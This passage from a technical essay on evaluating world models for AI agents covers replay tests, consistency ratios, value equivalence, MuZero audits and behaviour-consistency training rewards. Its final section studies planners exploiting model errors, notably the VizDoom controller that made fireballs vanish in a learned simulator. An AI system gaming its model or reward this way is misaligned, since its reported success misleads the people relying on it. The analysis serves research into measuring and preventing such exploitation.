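The conversion is even harder for text. The excess losses of the tokens in an observation add up, so an excess of 0.01 nats per token comes to 3 nats over 300 tokens, and Pinsker's inequality then no longer rules out any error, however large. Like exact match, total variation over wording counts a paraphrase as an error, so a model that always states the right facts in the wrong words has d = 1. The tester would have to parse the observations into states before measuring d, and would still have to find the worst case among more histories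 than anyone can list. For a language world model, the lemma is therefore more useful for explaining why horizon matters than for certifying a particular model.

### Do a language model's errors compound?

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun argued that language models' errors compound as they generate text. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.01, that is 37 per cent for 100 tokens and 0.004 per cent for 1,000.

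In the overlap argument, the same expression is a lower bound on how much the real and predicted distributions overlap. LeCun's argument turns it into a forecast by assuming that every step has the same, independent chance of error and that the model never recovers from an error. Both assumptions are doubtful. Many tokens could change without affecting the answer, and a model that writes out its reasoning can correct an earlier mistake.

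Even when the formula's assumptions hold, a small gain in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula to calculate the length at which success falls to one half, ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e). This is 69 steps for an error rate of 1 per cent and 693 for 0.1 per cent, a tenfold increase from an improvement of less than one percentage point.

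They then measured this with a task that gives the model a dictionary assigning a whole number to each of many five-letter words. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. It needs no outside knowledge and does not have to choose a plan, so any failure must come from carrying out the steps. All but the smallest of the models in this experiment were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. At a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, about half the runs would still be free of errors after 69 turns.

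Accuracy fell as the runs went on, and Sinha and colleagues separated two causes by editing the model's past answers in the history. When they corrected every past answer, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which they attribute to the length of the context. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and the drop grew with the share of wrong answers. They call this second effect self-conditioning. Their score at each turn measures only whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so an earlier mistake does not automatically count again. The errors were not independent, and the model did worse on long runs than LeCun's formula would predict from first-step accuracy.

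Larger models still showed self-conditioning, but models trained to reason before answering did not. In a separate test that packed many steps into one turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart R1 completed over 100. GPT-5, the best of the models Sinha and colleagues tested in 2025, completed over 2,100. These results contradict a general law of exponential failure, but they concern arithmetic with a known rule. A simulator also has to predict facts that it may not know.

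Whether a language world model recovers from a false prediction depends on where its next observation comes from. In model predictive control, the next observation comes from the real environment, so a false prediction lasts only until the agent acts. In a free-running rollout, the model generates each observation itself, so if it invents a key in a drawer, nothing outside the model contradicts it. More careful reasoning can make the mistake harder to notice by keeping the rest of the rollout consistent with the key.

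### The replay protocol

Li and colleagues built a test of complete rollouts in *From Word to World*. It reports three success rates for each agent.

- Real is the agent's success rate when it acts in the real environment.
- WM is its success rate when the world model supplies the observations and judges success.
- W2R is the success rate when the tester takes the actions that the agent chose inside the world model and executes them in the real environment, from the same starting point.

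The consistency ratio, CR, is W2R/Real. During replay, the agent does not see the real observations or change its plan. If the key is in the drawer in the simulated kitchen but not in the real one, the agent opens the real drawer, tries to take the missing key, and then fails to open the door.

They fine-tuned two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 40,000 recorded runs for each of three text games and 70,000 for WebShop. A fifth environment, StableToolBench, has only single-turn interactions, so replay does not apply to it. The Qwen model predicted 48.90 per cent of StableToolBench's outputs exactly. The table gives the Qwen model's results on the other four environments, averaged over seven agents.

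| Environment | One-step exact match | Real | WM | W2R | CR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 99.87% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.60% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.60% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.05% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

The Llama model's ratios were similar, at 0.98, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.76. TextWorld scores lower than WebShop on exact match but much higher on replay, partly because TextWorld can describe the same state in several ways and exact match counts only one of them as correct.

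LeCun's formula also fits these figures badly if every inexact prediction counts as a fatal error. Runs in *Beyond State Consistency*, which uses TextWorld and WebShop, last around ten steps on average. If errors were independent, the exact-match rates imply that all ten predictions would be right in 3 per cent of TextWorld runs and 10 per cent of WebShop runs. Most of the mismatches evidently did not ruin the agents' plans.

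The errors that ruined plans in WebShop came largely from the search results, which the model has to invent. When Li and colleagues started the rollouts from real search results, the ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. A tester who finds a low ratio can look for its cause in the same way, by replacing one kind of prediction at a time with the real observation.

The ratio also depends on the agent. In WebShop, it ranges from 0.16 for GPT-4o mini to 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The overall ratio of 0.67 is the average W2R divided by the average Real, which gives more weight to agents that succeed often; the plain average of the seven ratios is 0.59. Li and colleagues suggest that weaker agents reach situations that the GPT-4o training runs do not cover. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, they replaced 4,000 GPT-4o runs with 1,000 from each of four agents. The ratio for GPT-4o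 mini, which was not among the four, rose from 0.49 to 0.81, but the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was among them, fell from 0.87 to 0.75.

A world model with a poor replay score can still be useful for a short query. A purchase ends a WebShop run, so Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout first and buy only if the world model predicted success. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4 to 34.9 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo gained 15.6 percentage points with a limit of two checks but 9.3 with a limit of four, so allowing more checks did not always help.

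### Matching the successes task by task

The consistency ratio can exceed 1. GPT-4.1 solved 43.4 per cent of SciWorld tasks when it acted in the real environment, but the actions it chose in the Qwen world model solved 46.3 per cent when replayed in the real environment, for a ratio of 1.07. Li and colleagues take a value above 1 to mean that simulated rollouts outperform real execution. But the tasks solved in the two cases can differ. Suppose an agent solves 20 of 100 tasks in the real environment, and the replay solves 14 of those and 8 others. The ratio is 22/20, or 1.1, although the replay failed on 6 tasks the agent had solved.

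*Beyond State Consistency* therefore uses the pairwise consistency ratio, the fraction of the tasks solved in the Real run that replay also solves. It is 14/20, or 0.7, in this example, and it can never exceed 1. When the paper tested the WebShop model from *From Word to World* with an agent built on Qwen3-8B, the agent solved 29 of 200 tasks in the real environment and 24 on replay, but only 10 tasks were solved in both. The aggregate ratio was 0.83 and the pairwise ratio 0.345.

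Some of this disagreement may come from the agent. If it samples its actions, two runs in the real environment will also solve different tasks. The experimenters removed that randomness by always using the agent's most likely output, but a small change in the wording of an observation can still lead an agent to act differently. Running each agent twice in the real environment, with the second run's observations reworded but their meaning unchanged, would show how much disagreement to expect from a faithful model.

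In WebShop, 84 per cent of the Qwen3-8B agent's simulated runs reached the limit of 50 steps. Among tasks whose simulated runs ended earlier, the pairwise ratio was 0.714. These tasks are probably easier, so the figure is not a fair estimate for all tasks, but it suggests that the overall ratio is low largely because the agent gets stuck in simulation.

### Success that exists only in the model

The pairwise ratio starts from real successes, so it misses tasks that an agent solves only in the world model. In TextWorld, *Beyond State Consistency* found that an agent built on the small Qwen3-0.6B solved none of the 200 tasks in the real game but 85 in the world model. GPT-5 had no false successes of this kind. The much larger Qwen3-32B solved 97 per cent of the tasks in the real game and 100 per cent in the world model, but its actions from the world model solved only 49 per cent when replayed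 in the real game.

The largest gap appears when a language model simulates an environment from a prompt, without training on that environment. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with Trace2Env, which extracts rules and examples from recorded runs. During a Trace2Env simulation, a language model uses these rules and examples to update an explicit list of facts about the current state and write the next observation. A separate program checks proposed changes to the state before they take effect.

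| Simulator | Environment | Real | WM | W2R | CR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt only | ALFWorld | 93% | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |
| Trace2Env | ALFWorld | 93% | 88% | 85% | 0.91 |
| Prompt only | SciWorld | 85% | 92.5% | 45% | 0.53 |
| Trace2Env | SciWorld | 85% | 87.5% | 60% | 0.71 |

The prompted model looks better in both environments when judged by success inside the simulation. In one ALFWorld run, the agent used a "put" command that the game does not support. The prompted model predicted that the object was in place, and the run continued from there to a false success. Trace2Env predicted that nothing would happen, and the agent went on to find the correct command, "move". The prompted model's single error was enough to cause the false success, and it was the unrecoverable kind that LeCun's argument assumes.

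Long and colleagues ran 100 ALFWorld tasks and 40 SciWorld tasks, so the ALFWorld difference is far too large to be due to chance, while the SciWorld figures are less precise. The result shows that a high success rate in a simulation is no evidence that the simulation is accurate. This does not mean that simulators need fine-tuning, since Trace2Env changes no model weights and built its ALFWorld records from 40 successful runs.

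### Ranking agents inside the model

Sometimes the tester only wants to know which of several agents is best. A world model can show this even if it gets every success rate wrong, as long as it ranks the agents correctly. The test of policy-ranking agreement runs each agent in both the world model and the real environment, then compares the two rankings. *From Word to World* gives an example in its WebShop results for the Qwen model.

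| Agent | Real success | Success in the model | Real rank | Rank in the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 49.0% | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 33.0% | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 17.4% | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 21.1% | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 12.2% | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17.7% | 14.9% | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.0% | 4.9% | 7 | 7 |

The model underestimates every agent, with an average of 21.8 per cent against 30.2 in reality. But only two adjacent pairs change places. Four agents are each one rank out, so the squared rank differences add up to 4, and Spearman's rank correlation for seven agents is

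1 − 6 × 4/(7 × (7² − 1)) = 1 − 24/336 ≈ 0.93.

The two pairs of agents that swap ranks differ by only 4.4 and 3.4 percentage points in real success rate. Even with 200 tasks per agent, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The correlation is also high partly because the chosen agents vary so widely, with real success rates from 6 to 61 per cent. Agents with similar success rates would be a harder test.

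For SciWorld, the same calculation gives an average success rate of 42.1 per cent in the model against 45.4 per cent in the real environment, and a consistency ratio of 0.91, but a rank correlation of only 0.68. GPT-4 Turbo ranks second in the model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fourth, although their real success rates are 37 and 66 per cent. Ranking the agents by W2R instead raises the correlation to 0.96. Claude's actions succeeded in 58 per cent of replays but only 46 per cent of simulations, so the world model must have scored some working action sequences as failures. A world model can therefore estimate the average success rate well but rank the agents poorly, or do the opposite, as in WebShop.

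*Beyond State Consistency* reports correlations between simulated and real leaderboards of 0.946 for WebShop and 0.846 for TextWorld, using the models from *From Word to World*. The TextWorld figure comes from the same evaluation in which the smallest agent had 85 false successes. If that agent ranks last in the real environment, its score could be 40 points higher in the simulation and it would still rank last. The error would not affect a choice among these agents, but it would badly mislead someone deciding whether the smallest one was ready to use.

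Ranking agreement also applies only to the agents tested, none of which had trained in the world model or searched it for high scores. A planner produces new behaviour by doing so, and its rank may depend on model errors that the other agents never encountered.

### Where replay breaks down

Replay assumes that the same actions have the same effects each time. In a random environment, even a perfect model can fail the test. Suppose a stiff door opens with probability one half on each attempt, and the agent keeps trying until it opens, then walks through. The agent always succeeds, both in reality and in a perfect model. But if the simulated door opened on the first attempt, then during replay the agent tries the real door only once before walking, which fails half the time. Averaged over all possible numbers of simulated attempts, replay succeeds in two thirds of runs. The perfect model therefore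 has a consistency ratio of 0.67, as low as the figure for WebShop.

The tester can detect this with a control run, replaying the actions from one real run in a second real run. In this example, the replay also succeeds two thirds of the time, so the door, not the model, causes the shortfall. Comparing Real with WM avoids the problem because the agent can respond to what happens in both. That comparison needs more runs to average out the chance events, and it doesn't show whether the agent succeeded in the model for reasons that hold in reality.

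Replay also needs a real environment that can return to the same starting point, such as a text game or a saved virtual machine. A live website may have changed its prices or sold out of an item by the time of the replay, and an agent can't take back an email it has sent. If fresh tasks of the same kind are available, the tester can still estimate average success rates and rank agents, but can't compute a pairwise ratio without repeated attempts at the same task.

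A simulator is hardest to test when nobody can run the environment it simulates. *Qwen-AgentWorld* lists irreversible operations, proprietary systems and systems with no public implementation among the uses for a language world model. Long and colleagues designed Trace2Env for cases where only recordings survive. They could replay actions in ALFWorld and SciWorld because both games still run. They did not have the original environments for their Android and software-engineering recordings, so they had to score single predicted observations against held-out records. Good replay results in a similar environment that still runs would be some evidence for the simulator, but only if it makes similar errors in both environments.

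## Whether a model preserves values and decisions

The replay protocol compares success rates, which are expected returns averaged over many starting tasks. This average is not enough for planning, because a planner compares the returns of different actions from its current state. Value equivalence specifies exactly which values a model has to get right.

### Value equivalence

A value function gives the expected return from each state when the agent follows a certain policy. Algorithms usually compute it by starting from any guess v and repeating the Bellman update,

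T(π, v)(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

where the policy π chooses the action in state s, and the model supplies the reward r and the next state s′. The new estimate for a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted old estimate for the next state. With enough repetitions, any starting guess converges to the policy's value function.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if the Bellman update gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets, at every state. The definition does not require the models to predict the same observations.

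Suppose the delivery robot starts in a loading bay and drives to a junction, where it chooses between the safe route, which succeeds with probability 0.6, and the shortcut, which succeeds with probability 0.2. A screen at the junction shows a red or a blue advertisement with equal probability, and the colour affects nothing. A learned model predicts both success rates correctly but always predicts a blue advertisement. Success earns 1 point, and γ is 0.9.

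| Policy | Real value at the loading bay | Value in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always take the safe route | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Always take the shortcut | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Safe route on red, shortcut on blue | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Half of the model's observations at the junction are wrong, and its log loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to something that happens. It is still value equivalent to the real environment for the first two policies and their value functions.

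The third policy breaks the equivalence because it reacts to the advertisement. Adding a function can break it too. If the function is 1 at the junction when the screen is red and 0 everywhere else, one update gives the loading bay a value of 0.45 in reality and 0 in the model.

Each added policy or function imposes a further condition, which can remove models from the acceptable set but never add any. The true model always remains in the set. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, a transition model has 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 free probabilities. Each pairing of a policy with a function gives one equation per state. Four policies that each always choose a different action, paired with five functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, therefore give 200 equations. Grimm and colleagues prove a bound that implies at most 200 dimensions of freedom remain in this case. With ten such functions,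 only the true model remains.

They also prove that if a program can represent only a limited range of models, maximum likelihood, the usual training objective, may select one that is not value equivalent even though another model in the range is.

### Proper value equivalence

If only the true model meets the conditions, the learner again has to predict everything, including the advertisement. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by dropping arbitrary functions. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value function in the model as in reality. This criterion automatically ignores variables that don't affect the value of any policy in the set, whereas with decision-relevant prediction error the tester has to list the irrelevant variables.

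A model that is proper value equivalent for all deterministic policies gives each of them its true value. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same state, and at least one such policy is always optimal. The best policy in the model is therefore also the best in reality. Leaving out even one deterministic policy removes this guarantee, because that policy might be the only optimal one.

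The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the model of the junction gets the third policy wrong, which is a deterministic policy, but a planner that uses this model still takes the safe route, whatever the screen shows.

### The matching test

No one can check every policy, so a tester takes a sample.

1. Choose the policies. They should include the one that collected the training data, better and worse ones, and some that behave quite differently.
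2. Choose starting states and a horizon. In a text game, the tester can return to a recorded state by repeating the actions that led to it.
3. Run each policy from each state many times in the real environment and average the returns.
4. Do the same inside the model, then compare the two averages for each state and policy.

Separate comparisons matter because errors can cancel out in an average. A model that overestimates one state's value by 0.3 and underestimates another's by 0.3 gets the average right but may still lead a planner to choose the wrong state. But separate comparisons need many runs. If a policy succeeds about half the time, then with 100 runs in each world, a difference of up to about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

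A language world model with a success check can take the same test, with language agents as the policies.

### The MuZero audit

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, the best-known program with a model of this kind. MuZero turns an observation into a latent state and predicts how each action changes that state and what reward follows. It also predicts a value and a policy from each latent state. Its original training compares these predictions with real rewards and with the results of its own planning, never with future observations. Grimm and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, training with a simplified version of this loss also reduces the error in proper value equivalence.

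That result describes the aim of the training. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how far the program achieves it. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then took action sequences from a policy running in the real environment, fed them to the model, and compared the discounted sum of predicted rewards with the real one. They left out MuZero's separate value estimate for the end of the sequence.

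The first policy evaluated was the agent's own. The longest horizons were 10 steps for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 for Breakout, the same as in training. In all three environments, errors were close to zero at very short horizons and grew steadily with the horizon. Some growth is inevitable, because a longer sum contains more rewards to get wrong. But a value-equivalent model would have no error at any of these horizons, and the learned model had errors even for the policy that had collected its training data.

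The models were less accurate for unfamiliar behaviour. The researchers listed every possible action sequence of 8 steps in Cart Pole and 4 steps in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. Less likely sequences had larger errors. No sensible agent would choose many of these sequences, so the researchers also saved each agent at several points in training and used the model from one point to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy saved at the same point. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies their agents learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because 5 steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

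If a model underrates a better policy, a planner using that model has no basis for choosing the policy. To test the effect on planning, the researchers ran Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and concentrates on the promising branches. They replaced MuZero's value estimates with random rollouts in the model, so the result would depend on the model itself. When the search started with no preference among actions, it worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though much less well than the same search with the true rules. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

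MuZero normally guides its search with its learned policy. Planning with this guidance outperformed the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. The guidance also kept the search near familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. In Cart Pole, value errors were smaller along guided searches than along unguided ones. MuZero's success is therefore weak evidence that its model could support a different planner, or the same planner without guidance.

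### Why MuZero plays well anyway

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) studied a version of MuZero with an added network that turns latent states back into pictures of the game. The pictures became less accurate the further ahead the model predicted, especially in Atari games. But tree search averages the values of many predicted states. In Go on a small board, this average was much more accurate than the value of a single state predicted far ahead, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference, which suggests that the errors there are mostly in one direction.

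More search helped in Go and in Gomoku, a game where players try to place five stones in a row. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move. A test with a small search budget can therefore miss errors that only hurt performance at larger budgets.

Predicting both observations and values can make a model more useful outside its training conditions. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, added such predictions to MuZero and trained it on 500 levels of each of 16 games. The additions improved its performance on unseen levels. They helped less when a simulated robot arm faced new tasks with new reward functions. Value equivalence does not ensure that a model will work for a new reward function, because a model that is right for one reward may have discarded information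 that another depends on.

### Training losses built on values

A program can train its model to give correct values instead of testing for them afterwards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the basic method. For each recorded state and action, the loss compares the expected value of the next state under the model with the true expected value, for a chosen class of value functions. Errors that change none of these expectations do not increase the loss.

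True expectations are rarely available, so programs sample one next state from the model and square the difference between its value and that of the recorded next state. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that this shortcut can select the wrong model when models are stochastic.

For example, on the robot's safe route, success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the true success probability is 0.6. If the model predicts success with probability q, its sampled outcome differs from the recorded one with probability 0.4q + 0.6(1 − q), which is also the expected squared difference. The correct model, with q = 0.6, has a loss of 0.48, while a model that always predicts success has a loss of 0.40. Training therefore moves the model towards certainty, because the sampled loss includes the variance of the model's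 own predictions.

Voelcker and colleagues subtract that variance, which they can estimate from two or more samples of the model. In this example the variance is q(1 − q), so the corrected loss is 0.24 for the correct model and 0.40 for the overconfident one. In small randomly generated environments, their correction reliably gave the lowest value error unless the environment was nearly deterministic. In simulated control tasks, it clearly helped a humanoid trained with a MuZero-style loss and made less difference for a dog.

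A deterministic latent model can avoid the problem by predicting a single state worth 0.6. A text model cannot, because in each text observation the parcel has either arrived or not. Voelcker and colleagues mention pretrained language models as a case where their correction would matter, since these models' outputs are normally sampled. Without the correction, a language world model trained on sampled value errors can therefore be expected to make overconfident predictions.

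### Functional consistency

Ordinary text comes without rewards, so it has no values to compare. The nearest substitute is to compare decisions. *Beyond State Consistency* defines a world model as functionally consistent with the real environment, for an agent π, if

π(· | h, ŝ) = π(· | h, s)

at every step, where h is the history up to and including the latest action, s is the real observation and ŝ is the predicted one. The agent must give every possible next action the same probability after reading either text.

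Commercial language models rarely reveal all these probabilities. The paper therefore uses a substitute, the behaviour consistency reward. It takes the next action a from a recorded run and asks a fixed language model, the reference agent, how probable that action is after each observation. With n tokens in the action, the score for an observation is

ℓ(s) = (1/n) ln π_ref(a | h, s)

and the reward is −|ℓ(ŝ) − ℓ(s)|. Training uses the exponential of this reward, which is simply the smaller of the two average token probabilities divided by the larger, with each average taken as a geometric mean.

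Suppose the recorded action is a click on a red shirt. The reference agent gives the action's tokens an average probability of 0.8 after the real page and 0.1 after a predicted page that leaves the shirt out. The score is 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. If the probability were instead 0.4 after the real page and 0.8 after the predicted one, the score would be 0.5. The measure also penalizes increases because a simulator that makes the right action too obvious will make weak agents look better than they are.

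### Dropping the target or the irrelevant items

The paper checked the measure on 100 recorded steps by damaging the real observations in known ways. One kind of damage removed items that did not matter to the next action, and another removed the item that the action needed. A good measure should give the second kind a lower score.

| Measure | Irrelevant items removed | Target removed | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
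| Behaviour consistency | 0.763 | 0.100 | Right |
| Agreement of chosen actions | 0.600 | 0.370 | Right |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.466 | 0.824 | Wrong |
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.803 | 0.961 | Wrong |
| BERTScore | 0.859 | 0.974 | Wrong |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | Tie |

BERTScore uses a language model to measure similarity of meaning. Like word overlap, it stays high when one product disappears from a long page, even if that product is the one the agent is looking for. Agreement of chosen actions checks whether an agent picks the same action from both texts, and it gets the order right. However, it scores only 0.740 when the observation is left unchanged, which means that much of the disagreement it records is not caused by the damage.

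The comparison somewhat favours behaviour consistency, because the target is by definition the item that the recorded action needs. The measure is computed on that same action, while the GPT-4o judge was not given it. The paper also tested a version that averages over several possible actions, which seems closer to the definition of functional consistency. That version ranked the two cases in the wrong order, with 0.210 for removing irrelevant items and 0.291 for removing the target. The paper attributes this to averaging, which dilutes the loss of the one action that matters. Another possible reason is that removing a product also removes the option of clicking on it, which changes the agent's choices even if the product was irrelevant to the task.

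### Training on WebShop and TextWorld

The researchers then used the measure as a training reward. They started with the world models of *From Word to World* and trained them on 4,321 recorded steps from WebShop and 6,000 from TextWorld. For each step, the world model generated five predictions, and training reinforced those that scored better than the rest of the group. Qwen3-8B was the reference agent. The table shows the pairwise consistency ratio before and after this training. This ratio is the share of an agent's real successes that replay preserves.

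| Agent | WebShop, Qwen model | WebShop, Llama model | TextWorld, Qwen model | TextWorld, Llama model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.345 → 0.483 | 0.345 → 0.345 | 0.678 → 0.730 | 0.563 → 0.621 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.455 → 0.485 | 0.485 → 0.515 | 0.500 → 0.536 | 0.634 → 0.706 |
| GPT-4o | 0.760 → 0.840 | 0.710 → 0.890 | 0.990 → 0.990 | 0.945 → 0.990 |
| GPT-5 | 0.730 → 0.740 | 0.690 → 0.720 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.935 → 0.990 |

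The ratio rose in 13 of the 16 cases and stayed the same in 3. Two of the ties were already at or near the maximum, but the third, Qwen3-8B in the Llama model of WebShop, was well below it. Many gains are small in absolute terms. In the Qwen model of WebShop, Qwen3-8B's ratio rose from 0.345 to 0.483 because replay preserved 14 of its 29 real successes instead of 10, and Qwen3-32B's gain was one task.

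The paper reports that 13 gains and no losses would be very unlikely by chance. That calculation treats the cases as independent, but they come from only four newly trained world models, each trained once, and the agents share the same tasks. The pattern is encouraging, but retraining could give different results.

Some of the improvement may come from further training of any kind. Training the Qwen model of WebShop with an exact-match reward instead raised GPT-4o's ratio to 0.816, a gain about 70 per cent as large as that from behaviour consistency. In the same model, a word-overlap reward lowered the ratio for both Qwen agents. Neither alternative beat behaviour consistency in any of the 16 cases.

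The clearest benefit of the new training was fewer false successes. In TextWorld, they fell from 85 to 19 with Qwen3-0.6B and from 69 to 34 with Qwen3-1.7B. Single-step accuracy, measured by exact match, fell in only one of the four world models, by 1.4 percentage points. In the Qwen model of TextWorld, it rose from 64.72 to 73.11 per cent.

Planning improved much less. In one WebShop experiment, the agent proposed five actions, the world model predicted the result of each, and the agent chose among them. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 14.5 per cent of tasks without this lookahead, 24.0 per cent with the original world model and 25.5 per cent with the newly trained one. The figures for GPT-4o were 19.0, 26.0 and 26.5 per cent. Most of the improvement came from adding lookahead. Out of 200 tasks, the new training helped Qwen3-8B complete three more and GPT-4o one more.

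The training also did not fix the most visible fault in WebShop. For four Qwen agents of different sizes, between 82 and 97 per cent of simulated runs still hit the 50-step limit, while no real run did. The paper attributes this to the world model failing to reproduce the signal that a purchase is complete. The training could not correct that signal directly, because the reward requires a recorded next action and no action follows the purchase that ends a run.

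### Decisions are not values

Neither functional consistency nor value equivalence implies the other. Suppose a customer's limit is $50, the real price of a shirt is $55 and the world model predicts $45. A careless agent that clicks "buy" in either case makes the same decision, but the model predicts success and the real purchase fails. Now suppose a small change in wording leads an agent to pick up the left of two identical keys instead of the right. Its decision has changed, but the value is the same because the keys are identical.

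The first problem may appear in the WebShop results. In the Qwen world model, behaviour training raised the pairwise ratio for all four agents but moved the simulated success rate further from the real one for three of them. GPT-5 succeeded in 39.0 per cent of real tasks, while its simulated rate rose from 39.0 per cent before the training to 43.5 per cent after. Differences of this size could be due to chance, but nothing in the reward would have prevented them.

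Like any score on recorded actions, the behaviour consistency reward also does not detect the model's errors about the alternative actions that a planner has to compare. This may be one reason why lookahead improved so little.

The choice of reference agent also matters. An agent that always clicks the first product will accept any page with the right product at the top, while one that reads customer ratings will react if they disappear. In the paper, retraining the Qwen model of WebShop with two other reference agents changed the pairwise ratios considerably.

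| Agent | Before training | Qwen3-8B as reference | Ministral-3-8B as reference | Llama-3.1-8B as reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.345 | 0.483 | 0.345 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.455 | 0.485 | 0.576 | 0.455 |
| GPT-4o | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5 | 0.730 | 0.740 | 0.782 | 0.730 |

Qwen3-8B gained most with itself as the reference and nothing with Ministral, although Ministral was the best reference for Qwen3-32B and GPT-5. No reference made any agent's ratio worse, so the measure captures something that agents share.

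A tester can reduce this dependence by using several agents, but fewer predictions are then acceptable, just as when more policies are added to the set for value equivalence. If any agent reacts to every detail of the wording, only the exact text will pass. The tester therefore has to choose agents that resemble the intended users of the world model. A control with reworded real observations is as useful here as it is for replay. Shuffling the contents of an observation without removing any words lowered the behaviour consistency score to 0.671, a larger drop than removing irrelevant items caused.

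## Whether a planner can exploit errors in a transition model

A planner uses a model to search for behaviour with a high predicted return. The prediction can be high because the behaviour is good or because the model overestimates its return, so predictions tend to be more optimistic for the chosen behaviour than for behaviour in general.

### Why the winning plan looks too good

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each of which would succeed half the time. The model's estimate of each plan's success rate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 0.75 on average. The planner picks that plan, which still succeeds only half the time, so the model overestimates the chosen plan's success rate by about 0.25 on average. This overestimate would be about 0.15 with 10 plans and 0.32 with 1,000,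 because a larger search is more likely to include a large error. Underestimates don't offset this, because the planner doesn't pick the plans they affect.

Real plans differ in quality, so a high estimate is also some evidence that the plan is good. If the true values in this example varied as much as the errors do, about half of the winning plan's apparent advantage would be real.

The exploitation gap is the return that a model predicts for the behaviour optimised in it, minus the return of that behaviour in reality. With the delivery robot's model A, the planner chooses the shortcut, and the gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Averaged over the recorded trips, A overestimates success by only 0.007, because few of those trips used the shortcut.

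The gap does not measure how much the planner loses by using the model. The table adds two models to the earlier example, in which the safe route's true probability of success is 0.6.

| Model | Predicted, safe route | Predicted, shortcut | Route chosen | Exploitation gap | Real success lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | Shortcut | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | Safe | −0.1 | 0 |
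| Optimistic about both routes | 0.9 | 0.5 | Safe | 0.3 | 0 |
| Pessimistic about the safe route | 0.1 | 0.2 | Shortcut | 0 | 0.4 |

The uniformly optimistic model has a gap of 0.3 but leads to the right choice. The pessimistic model has no gap and leads to the wrong one. The gap misses this error because the model is wrong about the route that the planner rejected. In general,

loss ≤ exploitation gap + (real return of the best policy − its predicted return)

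because the planner's choice has a predicted return at least as high as the best policy's. A small gap therefore guarantees a small loss only if the model does not badly underestimate the best policy.

### The fireballs in VizDoom

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a game based on the shooter Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 over 100 runs counts as solving the game.

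They recorded 10,000 runs of random play and trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict a probability distribution over the next image's 64 numbers, and whether the player would die. Together, the networks formed a playable imitation of the game. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a controller with 1,088 parameters to survive as long as possible in the imitation.

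In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some runs, stopped the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball began to form, the controller could move in a way that made the fireball disappear. These tricks don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a controller can find behaviour that leads to states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. Their controller also received the prediction network's internal state as input, which they compare to letting a player see the game engine's memory. This access gave the controller more ways to steer the model into an error.

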